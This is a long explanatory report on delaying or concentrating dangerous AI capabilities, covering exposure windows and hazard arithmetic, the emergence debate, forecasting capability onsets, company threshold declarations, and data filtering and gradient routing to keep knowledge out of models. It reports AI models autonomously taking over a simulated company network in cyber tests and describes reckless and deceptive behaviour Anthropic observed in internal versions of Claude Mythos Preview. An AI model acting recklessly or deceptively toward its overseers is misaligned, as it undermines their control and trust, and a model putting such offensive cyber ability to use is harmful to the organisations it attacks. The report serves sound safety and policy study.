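# Delaying or concentrating dangerous AI capabilities in time

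## What does it mean to delay or to concentrate a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause great harm, either because a person misuses it or because the model does it when nobody wants it to. Companies and governments can try to stop such a capability from ever appearing. If that fails, they may still be able to delay its arrival or spread, or to shorten the time people live with it before a good defence exists. Whether either effort lowers the total danger depends on which of these dates it changes.

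### What makes a capability dangerous

Cyber attack is the best-measured case. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two general-purpose OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test. The models began with network access but no login credentials, and AISI told them only their goal, which was to gain administrative control of the company's research domain. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Some conditions favoured the models. The network had no human defenders, a misconfigured router made the start easier than AISI had planned, and AISI ran the models without their safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading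 the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The price of using a dangerous AI capability matters as much as the AI's skill. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that if capable AI hackers and virologists become widespread, rogue actors will face lower barriers to causing a catastrophe.

A model that knows virology well can help a student or a vaccine developer, but much the same answers could help a would-be bioterrorist. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the dual-use biology or offensive hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters, so nobody can recall it. But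 a count of refusals doesn't measure how much the answers would help an amateur in a real laboratory, so the biological danger remains uncertain.

Loss of control can occur without an ill-intentioned user, because a model may pursue aims that its developer never intended. A more capable model may also be harder to stop. The AI company Anthropic saw reckless and deceptive behaviour in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, but Anthropic did not claim that the final version was completely free of the behaviour.

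### The dates between training and defence

Delaying a capability can mean postponing any of several dates, and postponing one does not necessarily postpone the others. Mythos Preview and the models around it illustrate most of these dates.

A capability exists once a trained model has it, even if nobody aimed for it. Mythos Preview's skill at hacking arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In the model's system card, the document that sets out its safety tests, Anthropic describes "a striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's staff could use an early version from February 24, 2026, weeks before the public learned in April what it could do.

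Testers then have to discover the capability through elicitation, which means drawing out an ability that a trained model already has by prompting it, giving it tools or training it further. What they find depends on how hard they try and on whether their test is hard enough. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished, so the ability predated the newest model. AISI describes its results as a minimum, and a larger budget or a human guide might well raise them. A company that times its precautions by its test results may therefore start them late.

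The developer next decides who gets the model. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview and later released a stronger model in two forms. According to that model's system card, Claude Mythos 5 goes only to a small number of trusted partners, while anyone can use Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity. If the safeguards hold, the public can use the model but not its most dangerous capabilities, so an announcement that a model "is out" doesn't make clear who has access to those capabilities.

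After that, other developers catch up and release substitutes, models that give people what the original developer withholds. Open-weight substitutes matter most, because their makers cannot monitor users or withdraw access. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models at 4 to 7 months. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a slightly longer lag for the later GLM-5.3, but it uses a different measure, an index from the research institute Epoch AI, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again. AISI treats the lag as preparation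 time for defenders, which AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer.

The last date is when a working defence against the capability is in place, which can be long after the other dates. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the model had found what the company described as thousands of high-severity flaws in widely used software, and 99 percent of them had not yet been fixed. Programmers had patched some of the most striking, including a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Since fixes arrive one flaw at a time and protect only the people who install them, any single "defence date" is a simplification. It means the time when enough systems are safe that the capability no longer threatens a catastrophe.

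The dates don't always come in this order, and use can come before discovery. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before deploying Mythos Preview widely as an internal agent, but IST points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in the monitored internal use that followed.

### Postponing, shortening and bunching

The onset of a dangerous capability is the date on which a given actor can first use it. For one model, the onset may come in February for the developer, in April for selected partners, and a year later or never for the public. The exposure window runs from the onset for someone who would misuse the capability, or whose system may misbehave, until adequate defences are in place.

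The risk of misuse usually begins when the model or a substitute reaches people with bad intentions, but the risk of loss of control begins earlier, on the day the developer starts running the model. If a company keeps a misbehaving model in-house for six months, it protects the public from misuse during that time, but this does not by itself reduce the danger from the model itself.

Postponing the onset of a capability makes the window start later. If the defence date stays the same, the window also gets shorter. If the defence date is postponed by the same amount, the window keeps its length. Defenders can also shorten the window without delaying the capability, by finishing their work sooner.

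Concentrating danger in time can mean two nearly opposite things. It can mean shortening the exposure window, which is usually good because people are in danger for less time. It can also mean bunching, where several dangerous capabilities arrive within a short time of one another, which is usually bad. Suppose that cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers would each have an exposure window of six months. If they begin a year apart, defenders face them one at a time. If all three begin in March, the same officials and engineers have to deal with them all at once, with the same budgets, and six months may no longer be enough. A single model can cause bunching. The safeguards on Fable 5 have to cover both biology and cybersecurity because the underlying model has dangerous skills in both.

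### How timing changes the risk

Comparing these changes takes some arithmetic. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over every month of a period and the result is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability P of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

P = 1 − exp(−H)

where exp(−H) is the chance of getting through the whole period unharmed. The exponential stands in for a long multiplication. Getting through two years means getting through each of 24 months in turn, so one multiplies 24 chances that are each slightly below 1, and for small monthly hazards the product is very close to exp(−H).

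If the hazard is 0.5 percent a month and the exposure window is 24 months, the cumulative hazard H is 24 × 0.005 = 0.12, and the risk is about 11 percent. If the developer postpones the onset by 12 months and defenders still finish on their original date, the window shrinks to 12 months, H halves to 0.06, and the risk falls to about 6 percent.

But perhaps the defenders start work only when they see the danger. The onset comes a year later, so they start a year later and finish a year later. The window is 24 months long again and the risk is back at 11 percent. These two outcomes, and some others, look like this:

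| Case | Onset | Defence ready | Window | H | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | month 0 | month 24 | 24 months | 0.12 | 11.3% |
| Onset 12 months later, defence on time | month 12 | month 24 | 12 months | 0.06 | 5.8% |
| Onset 12 months later, defence slips 6 months | month 12 | month 30 | 18 months | 0.09 | 8.6% |
| Onset 12 months later, defence slips 12 months | month 12 | month 36 | 24 months | 0.12 | 11.3% |
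| No delay, defence 12 months early | month 0 | month 12 | 12 months | 0.06 | 5.8% |

In the fourth case, the delay gives people an extra year of safety but doesn't change the chance that the catastrophe eventually happens. Someone assessing the delay at month 24 might conclude that it had worked, because the risk up to then would be only 6 percent, against 11 percent without the delay. But the rest of the danger falls between months 24 and 36. The extra year is still worth something to the people who live through it.

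Delay therefore lowers this risk only if something else changes in the meantime; otherwise, it just postpones the danger. In the second case, the defence gets closer while the capability is delayed. The hazard rate could also fall. If the extra year were spent on partial protections that halved the monthly hazard to 0.25 percent, a full 24-month window would again give H = 0.06 and a risk of about 6 percent.

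The 0.5 percent figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured the real one. Published figures for loss of control are far higher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent over an 18-month sprint from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. That corresponds to H of about 1.39, or an average of nearly 8 percent a month. The same group suggests capping the risk at 1 percent a month for each company. These figures are judgements, and using them in the formula doesn't make them more reliable. The formula does show that when the hazard is very high, shortening the window reduces the risk less than proportionally. Halving H from 1.39 to 0.69, for example, lowers the risk only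 from 75 percent to 50.

### State hazard and step hazard

In the example, danger builds up month by month, but some dangers don't. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk grows for as long as the world remains in a vulnerable state. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates this with asteroids. A large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. A step risk (some writers say transition risk) comes from moving into a new state, and its size generally does not depend on how long the move takes.

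Gan applies this to AI. State hazard comes from models already in use, and it builds up with each month spent at a given level of capability, since every month gives the model, or the people misusing it, more chances to cause harm. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. If one such advance adds 0.05 to H, it does so whether the developer takes six months or two years. A slowdown therefore adds months of state hazard without changing the step hazard. A pause stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, but the state hazard from existing models continues.

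There is some disagreement about whether AI is a step risk or a state risk. The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) does the same for the first artificial superintelligence, because its arrival would either end in catastrophe or give humanity the means to prevent further ones. That reasoning fits a single decisive event, but it fits a hacking tool badly because attackers can keep trying until the vulnerabilities are fixed. State risk seems to be the larger part of the danger from misuse, and there is good reason to count both kinds of risk for loss of control, as Gan does.

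With step hazard, too, delay helps only if somebody uses the time. Waiting a year leaves the step hazard unchanged if the developer then trains the same model by the same methods, but may reduce it if the developer spends the year on safety research. According to Gan, nobody knows by how much. Waiting also adds risk, because humanity remains exposed to other dangers in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the choice to that of a heart patient who could put off a risky operation in the hope of a safer method, but who might die of the disease while waiting. Models of the best time for a pause are attempts to balance the reduction in step hazard against the risk added by waiting.

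### Changing the capability or changing society

If delay works only when something else changes in the meantime, it helps to know what could change. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five stages from an AI system to the damage it does: development, diffusion to users, harmful use, initial harm, and wider impact. In its running example, a criminal uses a model to write deceptive emails to a company's staff (harmful use), gets into the company's files (initial harm), and sells what he finds to a foreign state (wider impact).

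Measures that act on development or diffusion are capability-modifying interventions. A company might decline to build a system with a certain skill, train it to refuse certain requests, or release it in stages. These measures mostly move the onset. Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the harm later in the chain. Society can make the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can stop the attempt from succeeding (defence), for instance by training staff to spot the emails and letting very few people open sensitive files. Or it can limit the damage after the attempt succeeds (remedy), as hospitals do when they keep backup power. Adaptation brings the defence date forward or lowers the hazard in the meantime. Climate policy has a similar pairing of cutting emissions and building sea walls.

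Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because control over capabilities weakens with time. In 2020, the computing to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more developers can build a given capability, and some of them will release it without safeguards. Restrictions also limit good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology can't help people fighting a disease. However, they offer only a framework and don't claim that the specific measures they list would work. They also concede that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions, which is especially serious where even a brief lapse does permanent damage.

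Adaptation can be reactive, responding to harm as it appears, or proactive. Reactive adaptation produces the fourth case in the table, where the defence is delayed by as much as the onset. As an example of proactive adaptation, Bernardi and colleagues cite two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding software flaws to spread. Staged release involves both halves of the framework. It counts as modifying the capability because it acts on diffusion, but Bernardi and colleagues recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt.

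## Do dangerous capabilities arrive one at a time or together?

Society can prepare only if somebody knows roughly what is coming and when. Predicting this is harder if capabilities appear suddenly, or several at once. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how suddenly capabilities appear, and nearly all their evidence comes from harmless tasks that are easy to score, such as arithmetic.

### Sudden abilities and their critics

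A language model learns by predicting text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers use more compute (computing power) for training, but specific skills don't always improve so smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted it. In one of the paper's examples, a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped well above chance at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations of training. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations, five times as many, so the onset depends on how a developer trains a model as well as on the task.

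A model's failure at one scale can also mislead researchers about what larger models will be able to do. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word's meaning changes with the words around it. Its developers suspected that the model's design was partly to blame. But Google's later model PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, did better than guessing without the design change they had proposed.

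*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a model gets each token (a digit or a piece of a word) right with probability p, and an answer of L tokens counts only if every token is right. If the errors are independent, the model's accuracy is about p to the power L. As p rises gradually, accuracy on long answers stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply, even though the model itself has improved gradually.

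"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. The jump became a smooth improvement when the scoring counted wrong digits instead of marking each answer right or wrong. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under right-or-wrong marking, which earlier tests had been too short to show. The paper also examined the abilities that other researchers had called emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. More than 92 percent of them appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which give no partial credit.

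Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring can disguise gradual gains, but they thought this an incomplete explanation because performance also jumps on some multiple-choice tasks. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) goes further, arguing that a smoother score can measure the wrong thing, because a model may give the correct option a higher probability without getting better at telling it apart from the wrong ones. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a continuous score on two standard question sets and still saw the jump. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists other tasks where the jump persists, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

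The critics of emergence are probably right about much of the arithmetic, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because, as Snell and colleagues point out, the measure people care about in practice may itself be all-or-nothing. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to take over a network hasn't taken it over, though he may have stolen a lot along the way. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues give us reason to hope that there is a smooth trend beneath the jump and that testers could track it.

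Chance can affect whether a capability seems to arrive gradually or suddenly. Training starts from random numbers, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models of the same size that differed only in this random start. On an addition task with longer problems than they had trained on, many of the models fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. A developer who trains a single model at each size could therefore see either steady progress or a breakthrough, depending on which cluster each model falls into. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar effect during training. In its experiments, which use ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of small research models, the ability appears abruptly when a model learns which earlier parts of the text to consult for the task. The largest of these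 models has 410 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), and nobody has shown how much chance matters at that scale.

### How steady progress crosses a threshold

The same arithmetic applies to a long attack. If an attack has n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p to the power n. For 32 steps the results are:

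| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90 to 98 percent, it looks only slightly better at any one step, but its chance of completing all the steps rises from about 3 percent to about 52 percent.

AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint (a version saved later in training) did so in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard, these results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3 and 98.4 percent per step, so a gain of about two percentage points per step would have doubled the number of completed attacks.

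This is an illustration, not a fit to AISI's data. Real steps differ in difficulty, a model can often retry a failed step, and an early mistake may cause later ones. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the independence assumption isn't true even for the digits of a sum. With only ten attempts per version, luck alone would produce a gap this big fairly often.

Still, the formula shows why testers and attackers might disagree about when the same capability arrives. If a model succeeds in 3 percent of attempts, a tester who runs ten has about a 70 percent chance of seeing only failures and may conclude that the model can't do the task. An attacker who can afford 20 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding, provided that the failures don't alert anyone. At the typical price of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 20 attempts would cost about $3,400. Some attackers could easily afford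 that, so for them the capability arrives well before the model is reliable.

How abrupt the crossing is depends on how fast the error rate falls. Raising per-step success from 90 to 98 percent means cutting the failure rate from 10 percent to 2. At hypothetical rates of improvement, that takes about 14 months if the failure rate halves every six months, and less than five if it halves every two. People who measure the success of individual steps could see the change coming during that time, while those who count only completed attacks would see very few at first and then a sharp rise.

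### Forecasting an onset

General progress is easier to forecast than any particular skill. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models that were given different tests on a single scale of capability, and finds that the best ones have improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the trend continues, the best models would score around 4.4 by October 2028, but we couldn't tell from that score whether a model can help an amateur grow a virus.

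Forecasts of how particular skills improve with scale have a poor record. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or followed no clear trend. The trend could also change with the details of the experiment. For example, results on a test of common sense were irregular in one research group's data but followed a clean trend in another's. Since all the data came from two existing projects, the 39 percent figure may not hold elsewhere, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods could make such forecasts more reliable.

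By October 2026, researchers had made some progress in predicting capabilities. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) showed in *Small-Scale Experiments* that even models with only 4 million parameters follow regular trends in loss if researchers tune them thoroughly. They saw no trend with 4 training configurations at each size but got an accurate one with 256. They also rely on an earlier finding that models with the same loss tend to have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data. A developer who knows the loss at which a skill appeared in one model might therefore expect it at the same loss in the next. But this doesn't reveal the loss at which a skill that no model has yet shown will appear, and small errors add up when researchers extrapolate from small models to large ones.

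Dangerous capabilities usually raise this harder problem, because people want the warning before any model succeeds. Snell and colleagues attempted it with fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training on examples of one task. They noticed that a fine-tuned model starts to do better than chance at an earlier stage than a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and that more fine-tuning data moves the start earlier still. They write accuracy as

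accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the model's loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and A is how fast accuracy rises once the ability has appeared. As long as L is above E, the model only guesses. When L falls below E, accuracy begins to climb, so E marks the onset. After fine-tuning on D examples, the onset moves to

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data, fitted the curve, and then followed it back down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave them a prediction of when a stronger model would manage the task without fine-tuning.

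They fitted it to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On a broad exam and a set of school mathematics problems, the method predicted the onset from models trained with about a quarter of the compute. The other two tasks required models trained with about half. If a developer quadrupled its training compute every year, that would give between six months and a year of warning. OpenAI has predicted performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where its models already did better than chance.

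Snell and colleagues also tried a hard programming test on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 of that size.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, look for the smooth signal elsewhere, in how well a model predicts each next word of an expert's written solution. A model may assign high probability to the crucial steps before it can solve the problem by itself. Using this measure early in training, they extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of other methods. To forecast a model's ability to help make a weapon this way, however,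 someone would have to write out expert solutions for making it, which would itself be hazardous. Forecasters might have to use harmless tasks of similar difficulty instead.

It may also be possible to forecast when a capability will emerge from the inner workings of a model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their random start and recorded when each learned to continue a pattern it had seen earlier in the text. A simpler internal mechanism, which looks back at the previous word, always formed first, giving a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 percent of the run. Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance, and it was right for 19 of 20 models in two new set-ups. But in an artificial language where looking back was useful for other reasons, the same signal raised a false alarm in all ten models that never gained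 the ability, and a second signal was needed to rule these out. The study has a single author and used very small models. The method also requires knowing beforehand which mechanism a capability is built on, and nobody has a list of such mechanisms for cyber attack or virology.

Human forecasters haven't done noticeably better, as AISI's mistaken prediction about Zero Energy shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are and don't know whether new methods will help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study drafted mostly by language models and checked by researchers, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say it is hard to tell good forecasters from bad because the field has too few forecasts with known outcomes. They recommend tracking several indicators at once and preparing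 for a range of dates.

### Capabilities that already exist

Until testers manage to elicit a capability, a forecast of the next model's skills may miss something that the current one can already do.

Sometimes changing a model's instructions is enough to bring out a new ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once people prompted models to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that this kind of prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. In one experiment they describe, extra training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only models with around 100 billion. Another team soon got a similar benefit in smaller models of a different design. So testers who reject a technique after trying it on a small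 model may miss what it would do for a large one.

Fine-tuning can also bring the onset forward. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, a few hundred examples were often enough to get better-than-chance answers from a model that had only been guessing. They don't know whether the training brings out an existing ability or speeds up the learning of a new one. The difference hardly matters to someone who has downloaded a model and wants to misuse it. But Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning helps less when a task combines many skills, as a long cyber attack does, so their results may exaggerate how much a few hundred examples would help an attacker.

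Elicitation also makes a model's release date an unreliable sign of when a dangerous capability arrives. If someone finds a better elicitation technique a year after release, the model becomes more dangerous even though its developer hasn't changed it, and if it is an open-weight model, nobody can recall it.

### Have the dangers bunched?

There is good reason to expect dangerous capabilities to arrive together, because several may depend on the same skills. The general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy that made Mythos Preview good at hacking would also help a model automate AI research or plan a laboratory experiment.

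General progress needn't bring dangerous capabilities all at once. Suppose a model is equally reliable at each step of several different tasks, and its failure rate per step halves every six months. It completes a 32-step task half the time once that rate has fallen to about 2.1 percent. It reaches the same success rate on a 40-step task about two months later, but on a 320-step task only after about 20 months. The model therefore reaches that success rate at about the same time on tasks of similar length, and later on much longer ones. A danger that also depends on something else, such as a person's skill with laboratory equipment, may come later still. The irregular results for individual tasks also suggest that capabilities needn't arrive together. If only 18 of 46 skills follow a smooth trend, general progress is a rough guide to the order in which they arrive.

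The nearest thing to a historical record is the dates on which companies declared that their models had reached danger thresholds. OpenAI declared in July 2025 that its models had reached its High level in biology. It declared High in cyber in February 2026 and Critical in cyber in September 2026, each about seven months after the previous declaration. Anthropic has declared that its models have passed CB-1, its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not passed CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. On this evidence, dangerous capabilities have arrived months apart, with cyber moving faster than biology.

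Declared dates are a poor substitute for the dates when capabilities arrive, however, partly because companies often declare a threshold as a precaution. Karnofsky (2024) explains in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that most tests of dangerous capabilities are much easier than the real tasks. For example, a model might answer questions about biological weapons and still be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. Failing these tests is therefore fairly strong evidence that the danger is distant, but passing them doesn't show whether a model has the capability. OpenAI took this kind of precaution in February 2026, when it treated a model as High in cyber because it could no longer rule the capability out. The capability itself may have arrived later.

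Testers can also find a skill late, which causes the opposite error. Even a single model can have more than one candidate date. OpenAI announced in early August 2026 that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and declared that level on September 1.

Karnofsky proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such tests are slow and costly, but they would narrow the uncertainty about when a model crossed a threshold. Some uncertainty would remain, because success in a controlled test doesn't prove that the model would cause more harm in the world. Karnofsky argues that if a model passes even these tests, people should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly.

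The gaps between declarations also depend on where each company sets its thresholds. High in biology and High in cyber do not represent equal amounts of danger, and when Karnofsky wrote, companies had given little explanation of how they chose their published thresholds. If OpenAI had set its cyber threshold a little lower, the two High declarations might have come a few months apart, or in the same month. The dates rule out everything arriving at once, since Anthropic judged in June 2026 that CB-2 had still not been crossed. But each date could easily be wrong by several months, and an error that large would hide whether biology and cyber reached a dangerous level separately or nearly together.

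## Can training choices postpone a dangerous capability?

Even a developer who can't forecast a dangerous capability may be able to keep it out of a model. A language model gets most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict a vast amount of text that the developer has chosen. If none of that text explains how to make a virus more infectious, the model should contain little information on the subject. Developers can leave out whole documents or single words. They can also confine the knowledge to a part of the network that they later delete, or train the finished model to forget it.

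Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on models far smaller than frontier models, because each experiment requires training several models from scratch. Small models have no dangerous skills worth measuring, so in many experiments they remove harmless knowledge instead, such as medicine or the contents of Wikipedia's biology articles.

### Leaving out documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens of text. They listed technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents that could be relevant to weapons, then flagged any training document containing at least two of those terms. About 92 percent of documents were not flagged. In the strict version, they removed all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept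 the harmless ones, which cut the share removed in that phase from about 9 percent to 5. The filtering took less than 1 percent as much compute as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not hazardous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent on this test, while random guessing should score 25 percent. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version, they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably lower the models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

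A test at Anthropic had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data, and the model's score on the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because it removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. That margin was small to begin with, so the experiment provides little evidence about how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well. Scores on ordinary tests did not drop significantly.

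Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to know whether a filter works before training a model on the filtered text. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test examples. It was too expensive to run on the whole training text, so they tried it as a second step after a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the text filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered text. The test examples were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents were too different from them.

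### Leaving out words

A model can learn a capability from short passages in otherwise harmless documents. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French although its developers had trained it on English pages, because a few of those pages quoted French phrases. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to argue for filtering token by token. Filtering whole documents either misses such passages or removes the good text around them.

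Their classifier labels each token in context, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. The developer can then let the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them, or replace them with a blank marker so that the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, the subject closest to medicine. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. When asked open-ended medical questions, the filtered models sometimes repeated one word over and over and sometimes gave fluent but false answers, such as that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. Filtering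 tokens harmed biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

A model that has never read about a danger can learn to refuse questions about it better than one that has. After some training in refusal, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model with whole documents removed did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the model with blanked-out tokens only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easy.

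The main weakness of data filtering is that it depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Discarding anything remotely suspicious can compensate, but the model then needs more compute to learn the legitimate material from what remains.

### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Knowledge localization is meant to work even when the training text is badly labelled. The developer trains the model on the dangerous text but directs what it learns from that text into a small reserved part of the network. Training adjusts the network's parameters after each batch of text. When a batch is labelled as covering the dangerous subject, training adjusts only the reserved parameters. When a batch is labelled safe, the developer switches off the reserved part so that the rest of the network learns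 to work without it. Unlabelled batches can adjust any parameter. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

*Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the approach, applied it to virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. The labels were crude, consisting of just 20 tokens such as "genome" and "vaccine". After the deletion and some retraining on virology, the model's average prediction error was still 0.182 higher on weapons-related biology and 0.032 higher on ordinary web text.

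*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the reserved part was only one of 32 attention heads (which relate words to one another) and 64 of 4,096 other units. At any given level of general ability, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than one trained on filtered data, but it learned everything else about 6 percent more slowly.

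A second experiment shows why labelling errors matter less with this method. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories, aiming to remove its Spanish ability afterwards, and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise in Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changes that part, even when the text is unlabelled.

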